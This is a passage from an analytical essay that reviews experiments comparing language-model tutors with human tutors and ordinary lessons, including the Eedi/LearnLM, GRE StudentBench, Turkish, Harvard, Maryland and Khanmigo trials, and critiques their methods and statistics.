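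The best-known company hurt by chatbots is Chegg, an American firm that sold students subscriptions to worked homework answers. In May 2023 it told investors that ChatGPT was slowing its growth in new customers, and its shares lost nearly half their value in a day. In October 2025 it announced that it would cut about 45 per cent of its workforce, and blamed AI and a loss of visitors from Google. But its shares had also fallen by about half in a day in November 2021, before ChatGPT was released, when the company blamed weak college enrolment. Chegg was already struggling, and AI probably caused its collapse. Since students had mostly been paying Chegg for answers, its decline is only weak evidence about the demand for tutors who sit down with a child every week.

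Congress gave American schools about $190 billion in pandemic relief, some of which paid for human tutors, and districts had to commit the last of the money by the end of September 2024. England's National Tutoring Programme, which had subsidised tutoring in schools since the pandemic, also ended that summer. Schools would therefore have cut tutoring from autumn 2024 onwards even without chatbots. To attribute some of the cuts to AI, researchers would need to show, for instance, that districts that bought AI tutors cut more hours of human tutoring than similar districts that did not. The number of teachers is an even cruder measure of AI's effect, because it depends mainly on budgets and enrolment, and relief money had also paid for extra school staff.

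Most students ignore Khanmigo and Amira, which is another reason to doubt that either has displaced many tutors. General chatbots are more likely to have done so, because students choose to use them. A full-time mathematics tutor who commented on Meyer's article was not worried and had a waiting list of one and a half to two years. One tutor's experience can't show what is happening to tutoring jobs overall, but the tutor also estimated that the job was about 40 per cent remembering what was going on in the students' lives, 40 per cent building their confidence and 20 per cent teaching mathematics. If that is anywhere near typical, families could still have reasons to pay a person even if software explained mathematics as well as tutors do.

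### Government plans and bans

The British government plans to provide AI tutors for disadvantaged pupils. Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (1 December 2026) reported that researchers considered the evidence for such tools "lacking". England had stopped subsidising human tutors more than two years earlier, so AI did not cause that cut. But a cheap alternative may make it easier for ministers to leave the cut in place.

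Whether such a plan is fair to poorer children depends on what they would otherwise have. The Chicago Booth podcast raised the fear that rich children will get human teachers aided by AI while poor children get only the AI. Khan argues the opposite, that wealthy families will always find tutoring for their children, so keeping AI out of schools would hurt children whose families can't. Software that teaches less well than a person could still help a pupil who has no tutor, but a pupil who loses a human tutor to pay for it could end up worse off. Either pupil would have to use the software to benefit from it, and Khanmigo's record suggests that most won't unless an adult makes sure they do.

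Education Week reported in September 2026 that the two largest American school districts, New York City and Los Angeles, had announced bans on students' use of generative AI. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. The bans cannot explain why so few students had used Khanmigo by the time of Khan's interview, which took place months earlier. But they mean that whether every child gets a chatbot tutor now depends on school boards as well as on engineers and students.

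## 2024–2026: experiments comparing language-model tutors with human tutors

Most students with access to Khanmigo ignored it, but low use does not show how well a chatbot teaches the students who use it. To measure that, researchers need an experiment in which some students learn from a person and others from a language model. Few researchers have run one, and the experiments differ in how much of the teaching the model did.

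### Tutor CoPilot

Stanford researchers built Tutor CoPilot, which suggests what human tutors could say next during online sessions. The tutor decides what the pupil sees. Scaffold's *AI Tutoring and the Efficacy Question*, a review of the evidence and the market, describes a randomised trial of the tool with about 900 tutors and 1,800 school pupils. Mastery of the material was 4 percentage points higher among pupils whose tutors had the tool. For pupils of the lowest-rated tutors, the gain was 9 points. The tool cost about $20 per tutor a year.

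The trial compared tutors who had AI help with tutors who didn't, so it did not test whether AI could tutor alone. Mastery of a topic a pupil has just studied is also a narrow measure. Still, a cheap tool that brings weak tutors closer to average ones could be very useful to a large programme, which can't hire only good tutors.

### Google and Eedi's trial in British schools

In May and June 2025, Google and Eedi ran a trial in which LearnLM, a model Google had adapted for teaching, wrote the tutor's messages. Eedi is a company whose mathematics platform is used by hundreds of British secondary schools. The trial, reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five schools.

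Pupils received help when they got the first question of a unit wrong. Some always received a hint that Eedi had written in advance for that mistake. The rest had a one-to-one text chat with either a human tutor or LearnLM, chosen at random for each chat, so the same pupil could have both at different times. LearnLM received the question, the wrong answer, an explanation of the likely misconception, and instructions to guide the pupil by asking questions. One of 17 expert tutors checked each LearnLM message before it was sent and could edit or replace it.

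| Share of answers that were correct | LearnLM, checked by a tutor | Human tutor | Written hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 93.0% | 91.2% | 65.4% |
| At least one later question on the same topic | 95.4% | 94.9% | 86.8% |
| First question on the next topic | 66.2% | 60.7% | 56.2% |

The last row is the best evidence of learning, because pupils answered that question before getting any help with it. LearnLM led the human tutors by 5.5 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. Eedi announced that AI tutoring with a human in the loop "outperforms" human-only support. That is probably true of this trial, since the researchers put the probability at 93.6 per cent, but the interval includes a small disadvantage. The interval also makes it unlikely that the checked messages were much worse than those human tutors wrote themselves.

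The human tutors were a modest benchmark on new topics, however, beating the written hints by only 4.5 points. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a range of about zero to 10 for that difference. A Mr Barton Maths podcast interview with Eedi's Bibi Groot about the research suggests that tutors short of time tended to do the pupils' reflecting for them, while LearnLM kept asking questions.

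LearnLM's persistence was also its main problem. Tutors changed about a quarter of its 3,617 messages, and 44 per cent of those changes were to the pace of the conversation. One tutor said pupils got frustrated and "lost complete interest in the question". Another described pupils who had the right answer and wanted to leave while LearnLM was still asking them to explain it. Another fifth of the changes were to the tone, which could seem fake to pupils, especially with emojis.

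Accuracy was much less of a problem. The tutors found factual errors in only five messages, and Eedi's newsletter *AI in education 7* attributes most of these to the model misreading an image, such as mistaking answer B for answer A. Stanford's SCALE Initiative concluded in *Research Notes* that AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own". The trial can't support that conclusion because, although the model might have got the mathematics right without supervision, nobody tested how many pupils would have stopped paying attention.

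Having tutors supervise LearnLM may still affect how many tutors a school needs. Fourteen of the 17 tutors chose the ability to support several pupils at once as LearnLM's most useful feature.

### The GRE trial

Northcutt and colleagues tested language-model tutors without a supervisor in a study called StudentBench. In summer 2026 they invited about 70,000 American students, mostly aged 18 to 23, through the careers platform Handshake. Their analysis covers 2,383 participants, some of whom took part more than once.

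Each session began with a 27-question test of either quantitative or verbal reasoning, the same length as the real GRE section. Students then reviewed their mistakes for about five minutes, had an hour of tutoring, and took a second test with different questions. People who had written GRE questions for testing companies wrote new ones for the trial, because old ones might have been in the models' training data. The researchers varied which test came first so that an easier second test would not look like learning.

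Human tutors taught over live video. The 13 AI tutors, each a particular model at a particular setting, taught by text. All the tutors could see the student's mistakes on the first test but could not see the second test. A control group spent the hour watching educational videos unrelated to the GRE.

Northcutt and colleagues found that AI tutors trailed human tutors by 0.58 percentage points, or about a sixth of one question. The result passed the equivalence test at limits of 0.25 standard deviations and at the stricter limits of 0.20. Quantitative reasoning also passed on its own, but verbal reasoning did not, and the human tutors' average was higher in all three verbal domains.

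The paper also reports that the best AI tutor beat the human average in five of the seven domains, but this is much weaker evidence. With a dozen or so AI tutors in each domain, one would probably come out ahead by luck even if they all taught only as well as the human tutors. A different AI tutor led each domain, as would tend to happen by luck.

### Why 0.38 is not an ordinary effect size

Students with AI tutors gained 6.15 points more than the control group, which is between one and a half and two extra correct answers. The equivalence limits make it possible to convert this into standard deviations. A quarter of a standard deviation was 4.09 points, so:

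standard deviation of gains = 4.09 ÷ 0.25 = 16.4 points

AI tutors' advantage over no tutoring = 6.15 ÷ 16.4 = 0.38

That looks almost identical to the 0.37 that Nickow and colleagues first reported for human tutoring, but the units are different. An ordinary effect size divides by the standard deviation of students' scores. This one divides by the standard deviation of their gains, which measures how much some students improved more than others. If scores are equally spread out on both tests, the two are related by a simple formula, where r is the correlation between students' first and second scores:

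standard deviation of gains = standard deviation of scores × √(2 × (1 − r))

With a correlation of 0.5, the two standard deviations are the same and 0.38 needs no correction. If the correlation were 0.8, the standard deviation of scores would be about 26 points and the ordinary effect size would be 0.24. If it were 0.3, the effect size would be 0.44. The comparison groups also differ. Most programmes that Nickow and colleagues reviewed lasted weeks or months and served children who were also going to school, while the GRE control group watched unrelated videos for an hour.

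The choice of unit also affects the equivalence limits. On a 27-question test, lucky and unlucky guesses cause much of the variation in gains. Gains would vary more on a less reliable test, so the same limit of 0.25 would allow a larger difference in marks.

### What an hour of tutoring costs

The cheapest AI tutor ran on Gemma 4 31B, a small Google model, and cost 6.7 cents per session. The most expensive ran on GPT-5.5 Pro and cost $21.24. Northcutt and colleagues priced human tutors at $75 an hour, a rate one test-preparation business had published. They then divided the cost of a session by the average gain. Human tutors cost $4.81 per percentage point gained, 918 times as much as Gemma at $0.0052.

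This comparison is between the cost of running a model, excluding the staff and software a real service needs, and the price a customer pays for a human tutor. It also counts the whole rise in scores as the effect of tutoring. At $75 a session, a cost of $4.81 a point means that the human tutors' students gained about 15.6 points. Based on the trial's other results, they would have gained roughly 9 of those points without a tutor, presumably from reviewing their mistakes and having just taken a similar test. If only the extra points count, human tutoring cost about $11 a point, and Gemma would still be several hundred times cheaper.

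A bigger concern is that Gemma's cost figures imply an average gain of about 13 points, nearly 3 fewer than with human tutors, before any adjustment for students' starting scores. Gemma still narrowly passed its equivalence test, and five other AI tutors passed theirs. The researchers did not correct for running a separate test on each tutor, which makes it more likely that at least one passed by chance. The evidence is stronger for AI tutors as a group than for Gemma, the cheapest.

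### Human tutors, exclusions and the sponsor

The trial had far more sessions with AI tutors than with human tutors. One analysis used transcripts of 1,971 AI sessions and 135 human ones. The main equivalence test took into account that sessions with the same tutor are not independent, which left only 1.59 degrees of freedom, a measure of how much independent information a test uses. Such a low number suggests that a few people did most of the human tutoring. The result may be quite accurate for those people, but a different small group of tutors could have been noticeably better or worse.

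The researchers excluded sessions that students did not finish or that showed signs of low effort, such as very quick answers or frequent switching between browser tabs. They also excluded students who scored above 24 on the first test, because they had little room to improve. These rules are sensible for measuring what tutoring does for people who take part properly, but they could bias the comparison, because it is easier to abandon a chatbot than a person on a video call. If more bored students quit the AI sessions than the sessions with human tutors, the remaining AI students would have been keener than the human tutors' students. The same doubt applies to the TICCIT college courses of the 1970s.

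Handshake AI employed the researchers and paid for the study. They describe the result as a first step towards "recursive human self-improvement", in which people use better teaching tools to become able to build even better ones. The company has released the data and code, so others can redo the analysis.

### Teaching that experts like and teaching that works

Many researchers avoid the expense of a trial by having people judge an AI tutor's replies. In *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring*, Abdulsalam and Aroyehun (2025) analysed 296 conversations in which a pupil had made a maths mistake. Each conversation had replies from an expert tutor and seven language models, and 76 also had a reply from a novice tutor. Human judges scored every reply on whether it identified the mistake, showed where it was, offered guidance and told the pupil what to do next.

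The experts scored well, the larger models came close to them, and the novices scored badly. The models included GPT-4 and others of its generation, so newer ones might do better. The novices' low scores matter because researchers often use inexperienced people as the human standard, as in the Guru experiment.

The models wrote longer, more polite replies than the experts did. Their replies were also harder to read and less often pressed pupils to check an answer or explain their reasoning. Judges tended to prefer replies that pressed the pupil and to mark down very polite ones. LearnLM, by contrast, pressed pupils for too long, so how much a model presses pupils probably depends more on its training and instructions than on a fixed limit.

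A good reply is only part of good tutoring, and in the GRE trial it may not have been the most important part. The trial's organisers had 51 expert tutors compare pairs of AI-written lesson plans, more than 2,000 pairs in all. The experts preferred those by Anthropic's models, but some models they rated poorly produced gains as large as human tutors did. (The experts compared the AI plans only with one another, so their ratings do not show whether a person would have planned better.)

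Speed may explain part of this. The AI tutors' typical reply time ranged from 1.9 to 31 seconds. In the quantitative sessions, students who got faster replies sent more messages, those who sent more messages got more practice problems right, and those who got more right improved more. This doesn't prove that speed caused the gains, since the analysis was exploratory, with 276 comparisons, and the verbal sessions did not show the same pattern. But it fits the LISP tutor designers' finding that explaining students' errors made no difference to how much they learned.

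If most of the improvement comes from practice, a human tutor and a mediocre chatbot might produce similar results because both get students to do problems for an hour. The trial had no group that practised GRE problems without a tutor, so it can't separate the effect of tutoring from the effect of practice.

### Two studies from Cambridge

On 1 December 2026, Cambridge University Press & Assessment announced a study it had carried out, in *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*. The announcement described teaching mathematics with AI as "fast and largely accurate", but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes reported that, according to the study, one AI tool struggled to give students high-quality feedback. Weak feedback is a failing in a tutor, but the GRE trial suggests that how good teaching looks may be a poor guide to how much students learn. The finding would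 be direct evidence against parity if the AI tutor's students also did worse on a test they took without help.

Megan Ennion and Ros McLellan published a separate experiment from Cambridge's Faculty of Education in the *British Journal of Educational Technology* in November. *How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (Ennion, 2025) describes giving students aged 16 to 18 at a sixth-form college eight mathematics questions, deliberately harder than A-level students could be expected to manage. The researchers randomly gave each student access to a human teacher, a simplified version of Khanmigo or the internet. Students chose how many questions to attempt.

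*研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), a Chinese news report from 东方财富网, gives the main results for 149 students who worked with a teacher, an AI tutor or a search engine. Students with a teacher solved the most problems, and their ratings of how hard the work was fell the most between the first 20-minute round and the second. Students with the AI tutor reported more effort in the second round than those with a teacher. Afterwards, 5.8 per cent of the students with a teacher felt stressed, compared with 19.2 per cent of those with the AI tutor and 32 per cent of those with a search engine. The groups did not differ significantly in their willingness to take on hard problems afterwards.

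None of these outcomes measures learning, because students had help available while they worked. A student who solves more problems with a teacher may have learned more, or may have had better hints. The higher effort with AI is just as hard to interpret, since students have to work harder when a tutor is less helpful. Downes (2026), in *Human tutoring, generative AI tutoring and independent internet search*, suggests two reasons students found the work easier with a person. Human tutors may be better at motivating and challenging them, or machines may provide a different kind of support.

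The experiment took place at one college, and judging from Ennion's account, one teacher apparently provided all the human help. But it shows that a chatbot could match human tutors on test scores and still differ from them in ways that matter to students. Students may keep coming back to a tutor with whom they feel less stressed.

### Where parity has been shown

The strongest evidence that language-model tutors can match human tutors comes from a trial in which adults volunteered for a paid session, studied quantitative GRE questions for an hour and took a test immediately afterwards. A typical language-model tutor taught them about as well as the trial's human tutors did. In verbal reasoning, the evidence is consistent with either parity or a modest advantage for human tutors. Among schoolchildren, the best result came from a model whose messages all went through an expert tutor.

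Earlier software had already come fairly close to human tutors in direct comparisons. Northcutt and colleagues' advance was to match human tutors using ordinary language models and two sets of instructions, whereas the LISP tutor's designers had needed thousands of hours to write rules for one beginners' course.

A one-hour session with an unfamiliar tutor may leave out much of what a good human tutor offers. SCALE Initiative's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* cites research suggesting that consistently seeing the same tutor improves pupils' attendance, motivation and learning. The GRE tutors had no time to build an ongoing relationship with their students. In the Eedi trial, LearnLM had no record of earlier sessions, so it could not acknowledge in its greeting that it had helped a pupil before, as one of the human tutors liked to do.

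Children in ordinary classes can also respond to AI very differently from paid volunteers, and even adults may. Barshay, for example, describes an AI assistant that undermined college students' engagement and hurt their grades. In a trial that lasted months, human tutors would have time to get to know their pupils, and pupils might lose interest in the AI tutor.

Eedi has organised a larger British trial that should come closer to this. *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (Brazão, 2026) describes a plan with four groups. One group has human expert tutors and two have AI tutors. One of the AI tutors also receives each pupil's past results, earlier misconceptions and place in the curriculum. Groot argued in an interview with KRDO, an American broadcaster, that an off-the-shelf chatbot lacks this information and so can't adapt to a pupil as a human tutor would. The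 main outcome is the change in pupils' scores on STAR Maths, a standardised test, between the start and end of the trial, which was due to run until July 2026.

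## 2023–2026: experiments giving language-model tutors to students and classes

Most pupils who get a chatbot tutor have no human tutor, so the useful comparison for them is with ordinary lessons or practising alone. In experiments since 2023 that made this comparison, results have ranged from a gain of about one standard deviation to an apparent loss of more than a third of a standard deviation.

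### Practice and test scores in Turkey

In autumn 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues randomly divided nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school into three groups (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). The pupils came from about 50 classes in grades 9 to 11. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment consisted of four 90-minute mathematics sessions covering about 15 per cent of the course.

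Two of the groups practised with GPT-4, an OpenAI model. One used a version that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT and would give away answers. The other used a version whose longer instructions told it to help pupils find the answer without revealing it (Tech & Learning's *High school math students used a GPT-4 AI tutor. They did worse*). The third group practised without AI. All three then took a test on the same topics without help.

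According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, pupils with the plain chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than pupils without AI, but scored 17 per cent lower on the test. Pupils with the guarded version solved 127 per cent more than pupils without AI, and did no better or worse on the test.

A company could therefore advertise that its tutor more than doubled pupils' success, which would be true of the practice sessions, even though pupils had learned nothing extra. Knowledge at Wharton reports that pupils who had used AI overestimated how much they had learned, so their opinions would not have exposed the problem either. Skinner's 1958 evidence for his teaching machines was mostly opinion of this kind.

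Bastani and colleagues think pupils used the plain chatbot as a "crutch". The guarded version largely prevented the harm but produced no gain. That is discouraging because the test covered only what the pupils had practised, and narrow tests usually make a tutor look more effective. Newer models make fewer mathematical mistakes than GPT-4 did, which might help a guarded tutor but would not stop pupils from copying answers from an unguarded one.

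### Physics at Harvard and English in Nigeria

Harvard physics teacher Greg Kestin and colleagues reported a much better result in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025). They taught 194 undergraduates two lessons in consecutive weeks. Half learned the first lesson from a chatbot while the others went to class, and then the groups swapped. Students averaged 4.4 out of 5 on a test after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class, according to Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024). Kestin and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations.

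The class was a more demanding comparison than a usual lecture would have been. Kestin's students first work on problems together while he gives feedback, and short explanations follow. The chatbot took students through the same activities. According to KQED, it had instructions to reveal only one step at a time and to encourage students to try each step first.

The experiment tested students only on the two lessons it covered, so it can't show whether the advantage would have lasted or appeared in a final exam. Staff also supervised the AI sessions over Zoom, which made it hard for students to stop working. Some of the gain may have come from students working with the chatbot at their own speed, while a class has to move together. A well-designed set of exercises without AI might have produced that gain too. In Turkey, where the guarded chatbot made no difference to test scores, the comparison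 group already had time to practise the same problems individually.

The World Bank ran a longer trial in Nigeria in 2024. First-year senior secondary pupils stayed after school to practise English with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot based on GPT-4, while teachers guided the sessions. After six weeks, pupils randomly chosen for the programme scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the others on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. On the English questions alone, they scored 0.23 standard deviations higher, which is the fairer figure because the other pupils had little reason to know much about AI.

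An effect of 0.23 is large by Kraft's benchmarks, which is encouraging for anyone considering the same programme. But pupils in the programme received additional hours of English, a computer and a teacher as well as a chatbot, while the comparison pupils had no extra lessons. The trial therefore could not separate the chatbot's effect from the effects of the other components.

### The University of Maryland trial

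The University of Maryland built its own chatbot, the Virtual Study Assistant. Before opening it to all 40,000 students, the provost, Jennifer King Rice, asked researchers at the university to test it. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. Before answering, it searched the slides, readings and other materials that each instructor had chosen. By default it answered directly, but instructors could switch it to a tutor mode that guided students towards the answer.

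*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports an experiment with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in autumn 2025. The courses included English, mathematics, biology and social science. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same course or similar ones, then randomly chose which instructors in each group would get the AI tutor. Fifteen added it to their courses and 15 taught as usual.

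| Outcome, comparing sections of the same course | Effect of having the assistant (d) |
|---|---|
| Final grade | −0.37 |
| Pages viewed on the course website | −0.37 |
| Days active on the course website | −0.51 |
| Online participation, such as discussion posts, assignments and quizzes | −0.90 |

A fall of 0.37 standard deviations would move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 36th. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to college as for other students. Homework scores did not improve and may have fallen.

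When Liu and colleagues included instructors whose courses were similar but not the same, the effect on grades was −0.29, with a p-value below 0.10 but apparently not below the usual 0.05 threshold. In the summary of their October 2026 working paper, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, they reported only the larger figure and suggested that an AI tutor "may displace" students' existing work. In a revised version, they report both figures and replace "may displace" with "may reduce".

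### Whether to believe the Maryland result

Only about 15 per cent of students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40 per cent of those had only one session. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, education professor Bartanen (2026) considers this the paper's most important finding and complains that the summary left it out. Bartanen would have expected so little use to have no measurable effect, and writes that the results "lack face validity".

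Arithmetic supports him. If the assistant affected only the students who used it, their grades would have had to fall by an average of 0.37 ÷ 0.15, or about 2.5 standard deviations, and their participation by 6 standard deviations. Asking a chatbot a few questions is very unlikely to have effects that large. Either the assistant somehow changed the behaviour of students who never opened it, or something else caused most of the difference.

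Liu and colleagues favour the first possibility and ask readers to consider the wider AI environment. Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, notes that students could also use private AI tools. Perhaps having an official assistant made students feel freer to use ChatGPT for coursework. But students in the other classes could use ChatGPT too, so the official assistant would have had to change its users' habits a great deal. To test this, researchers would need to know how much both groups used other chatbots.

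The other possibility is that the two sets of instructors differed by chance. Randomly choosing instructors avoids one serious bias, since enthusiasts for AI could not put themselves in the AI group. It also means that the trial had 30 independent units rather than 2,379. With equal groups, the approximate margin of error is:

margin of error = 2 × √(4 × [ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n] ÷ J)

Here J is the number of instructors, n is the number of students each one teaches, and ρ is the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences between instructors. With 30 instructors, about 79 students each and a ρ of 0.1, the margin is ±0.24 standard deviations. If instructors made no difference to grades, it would be ±0.08. Comparing instructors of the same course should narrow the margin, but it leaves fewer instructors to compare.

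Grades make the problem worse because instructors award them, and they knew whether their own course had the assistant. Instructors of the same course may also set different exams or mark more or less strictly. Participation depends on the instructor too. An instructor who sets a weekly online quiz will record far more of it than one who sets quizzes on paper. If instructors who relied heavily on the website happened to be in the comparison group, participation would look lower in the AI classes even if nobody had used the assistant. Comparing each instructor's results with those from earlier terms would help to rule this out. A common exam, marked by people who did not know which students had the assistant, would be a better measure than grades.

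Bartanen also objects to calling the assistant a tutor, because only two instructors had tutor mode switched on at the end of the term. The researchers counted about 74 per cent of students' requests as asking for information, explanations or solutions. About 11 per cent involved practice or preparing for tests, and 0.7 per cent asked for feedback on the student's own work.

The trial is good evidence that few students will use a chatbot just because their university adds it to a course website, but weak evidence that the chatbot lowered their grades. Rice, a co-author of the paper, told Inside Higher Ed that the study produced no clear findings, and the university is still holding back the wider release. That seems sensible, since the trial gave the university no reason to expect a benefit.

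### Khanmigo in Tennessee

Low use also limited what a large school trial could show about Khanmigo. *One Click Away*, by Oreopoulos and Low, followed 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Randomly assigned pupils used Khan Academy's exercises with Khanmigo during daily remedial mathematics sessions that the schools already ran. This raised their scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as Khan Academy practice without AI.

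Of the pupils, 96 per cent tried Khanmigo at least once. But the median pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days, and in 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan prefers another of the paper's estimates, 0.14. This is the effect of taking part actively for a full year, rather than of being offered the programme. It combines the effects of the exercises and the chatbot, Khanmigo, so it doesn't show that Khanmigo added anything.

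### Goblins and the meaning of regular use

Pupils' use of the tutor looks more encouraging in the study of Goblins in Deer Valley, Arizona. Barshay reports that Jing Liu, who led the Maryland trial and also studied Goblins, wanted the two papers to come out together to show that AI in education is neither all good nor all bad. Teachers chose which problems to assign and could upload their own. Pupils got help one step at a time by typing, drawing on a virtual whiteboard or talking to a cartoon version of their teacher, which could speak Spanish and six other languages. Liu suspects that talking helped attract pupils who are often hard to engage, including those still learning English.

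The 0.11 advantage of pupils who solved at least two problems a week is only a correlation, because nobody randomly assigned pupils to do that many. The company says the study compared Goblins users with similar classmates who had the same teachers. That would remove differences between teachers, but not differences between classmates with the same past scores, such as whether they finish their homework.

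The programme encouraged teachers to use Goblins with struggling pupils, though some assigned it to whole classes and others ignored it. If teachers gave more problems to pupils who were falling behind in ways that past scores missed, the comparison would understate the benefit. It seems more likely, though, that keener pupils did more work, which would overstate the benefit. Accelerate, which commissioned the study, hopes to pay for a randomised trial.

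The study's threshold for regular use was also very low, at two problems a week, which the company estimates take about five minutes. Half the pupils met it, but only 6 per cent reached the more usual threshold of half an hour. The lower threshold is the right one if five minutes a week raises scores, but the evidence that it does is only a correlation.

Goblins claims much more in its marketing than the study supports. It attributes about 0.24 standard deviations of growth to solving two problems a week, more than double the 0.11 that Barshay reports, and treats the difference as caused by the product. It also advertises faster growth among pupils who solve ten problems a week. These pupils are probably the most unusual, so their results are even harder to attribute to the software.

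### Choosing the next Python problem

A University of Pennsylvania group that included Hamsa Bastani, from the Turkish study, compared two ways of choosing problems for students. Nearly 800 Taiwanese high school students took an optional five-month Python programming course with the same chatbot, which would not give away answers. The researchers randomly gave half the students a fixed series of problems, from easy to hard, and the other half a series that adjusted to each student (The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* (2026)).

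A program separate from the chatbot chose the problems, based on students' answers, how often they edited their code and the quality of their conversations with the chatbot. In VanLehn's terms, the experiment varied the outer loop, which chooses tasks, and kept the inner loop the same. Angel Chung, who invented the system, thinks a chatbot that only responds to questions can't personalise teaching enough, because students "usually don't know what they don't know".

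In the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, Bastani says that students with personalised problems scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher on the final exam. Beginners gained from the personalised problems, but students who already knew some Python did just as well with the fixed series. Students from less elite schools also seemed to benefit more.

Students with personalised problems practised for about an hour per module, while the others practised for half an hour or less. Bastani calls the gain "essentially free", since it took no extra teaching time, but it did take more of the students' time. The researchers think that well-chosen problems kept students engaged and that the extra practice helped them learn. That is plausible, and schools would value software that gets pupils to practise longer. But the experiment does not show that an hour of personalised practice teaches more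 than an hour of ordinary practice. It also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether the chatbot helped.

Chung and Bastani equate an effect of 0.15 with six to nine months of schooling, though both admit that the conversion is imprecise. Accelerate equates Goblins' 0.11 with three months. Accelerate's Matthew Steinberg equated 0.29 from human tutoring with only about four months, but for younger children, who normally learn more in a year. The World Bank put the gains in its Nigerian trial at one and a half to two years. These conversions depend too much on pupils' ages and the quality of their ordinary schooling to be useful for ranking tutors.

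### What is typical

Sound experiments are rare, and the ones that attract attention may not be typical. Education Week reported in November 2026 that a Stanford review of 1,686 papers on AI in education found only 52, about 3 per cent, that could test cause and effect. An earlier Stanford review that year found 20 such studies among more than 800 papers, and none of the 20 took place in American schools, according to Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026). In the 1990s, Corbett and colleagues made much the same complaint about research on intelligent tutoring systems.

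In the 52 studies, students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did their work for them. Neither use helped consistently, so the Turkish result seems more typical than the Harvard one.

Averaging the wider literature gives much more positive results. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, describes an audit of reviews that combined studies of AI in education. All 39 reviews reached positive conclusions, but the auditors found serious flaws that peer review had missed. Combining studies can reduce the effect of chance, but it can't correct unfair comparisons in the original studies.

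### What separates gains from losses

Researchers have tested whether it matters if a chatbot gives away answers. In the Turkish trial, pupils randomly assigned a version that gave answers did worse on the later test than those assigned one that didn't. The version that withheld answers also had teachers' notes on each problem, so withholding answers may not explain the whole difference. In a Carnegie Mellon mathematics course, students who relied more on an answer-giving chatbot did worse in exams, while those who relied more on a program that only pointed out flaws in their proofs did better (Edtech Insiders' *Balancing the Equation*). This is another correlation, and weaker students may have been more likely to ask for answers.

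Withholding answers can prevent harm without producing a benefit. The schools in Tennessee had Khanmigo set to coach pupils rather than give answers. In *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, Barshay (2026) reports that the pupils took little interest in it.

A tutor could avoid that problem by starting the conversation itself. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested a program called NUMI with more than 6,000 middle school pupils in Tennessee. Half had an AI tutor that took them through their mistakes, and half had the same software without AI. In each half, some pupils, chosen at random, had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, a simple form of mastery learning.

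The researchers also randomly assigned each pupil one of two sets of topics to practise. A week later, everyone took a test on both sets. The plan for the analysis, *NUMI, Mastery Learning, and Short-Duration Math Practice* (2026), compares each pupil's results on the topics they had practised with those they hadn't. A pupil who is good at mathematics should do well on both, so ability mostly cancels out. FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor* reports that pupils learned slightly more when they had both the AI tutor and the three-in-a-row rule.

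NUMI is the best evidence so far that a tutor that acts on a pupil's mistakes can help, at least when pupils then have to show they have understood. But every pupil given an AI tutor got this kind, so the trial couldn't compare it with one that waited for questions. The idea that Khanmigo would have worked better if it had spoken first is still conjecture, based on comparing different products in different trials.

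People can also prompt students to use a tutor. *Access is Not Enough*, by Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, reports two randomised trials of an AI reading tutor in elementary schools. Nearly half the children left to use it independently never did, even though their schools had set aside time for it. Other children had an adult with them to keep them engaged, not to teach them. Stanford SCALE's *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* concludes from studies of this kind that human oversight increases engagement but not achievement.

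Barshay suggests that teachers' control over assignments may explain why so many pupils used Goblins a little, and points to the earlier success of ASSISTments, where teachers also set the work. This is a reasonable guess, but neither study randomly varied who chose the problems, and both products also gave instant feedback, which could be another explanation.

The idea that chatbots displace better ways of studying has the least direct support. In the Maryland classes with the assistant, students who used it were more likely than non-users to say they had asked their instructors fewer questions. Some of that would do no harm, since asking a chatbot for an essay's due date saves time for both student and instructor. Asking it for a solution instead of attempting the problem could do harm, and the Turkish test scores suggest that this happens. To measure displacement properly, researchers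 would have to record how students spent their study time with and without a chatbot. The Python experiment recorded practice time, but every student in it had a chatbot.

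## Using the record to forecast AI in other expert jobs

Tutoring offers nearly seventy years of predictions that a machine would do an expert's job. The table scores the main ones on capability, learning, uptake and substitution. Each verdict applies to the prediction's deadline if that has passed, and otherwise to December 2026. A dash means the forecaster made no clear claim of that kind.

| Forecaster | Horizon | Capability | Learning effect | Uptake | Substitution |
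|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skinner, 1958 | No date | Partly right: practice and feedback | Not shown | — | — |
| Suppes, 1966 | "A few more years" | Wrong | Not shown | Wrong | — |
| Silberman, 1966 | 5 to 15 years | Right to doubt early dialogue | — | Roughly right | — |
| Suppes, 1979 | 1990 for schools, about 2020 for dialogue | Right | — | Too vague to score | — |
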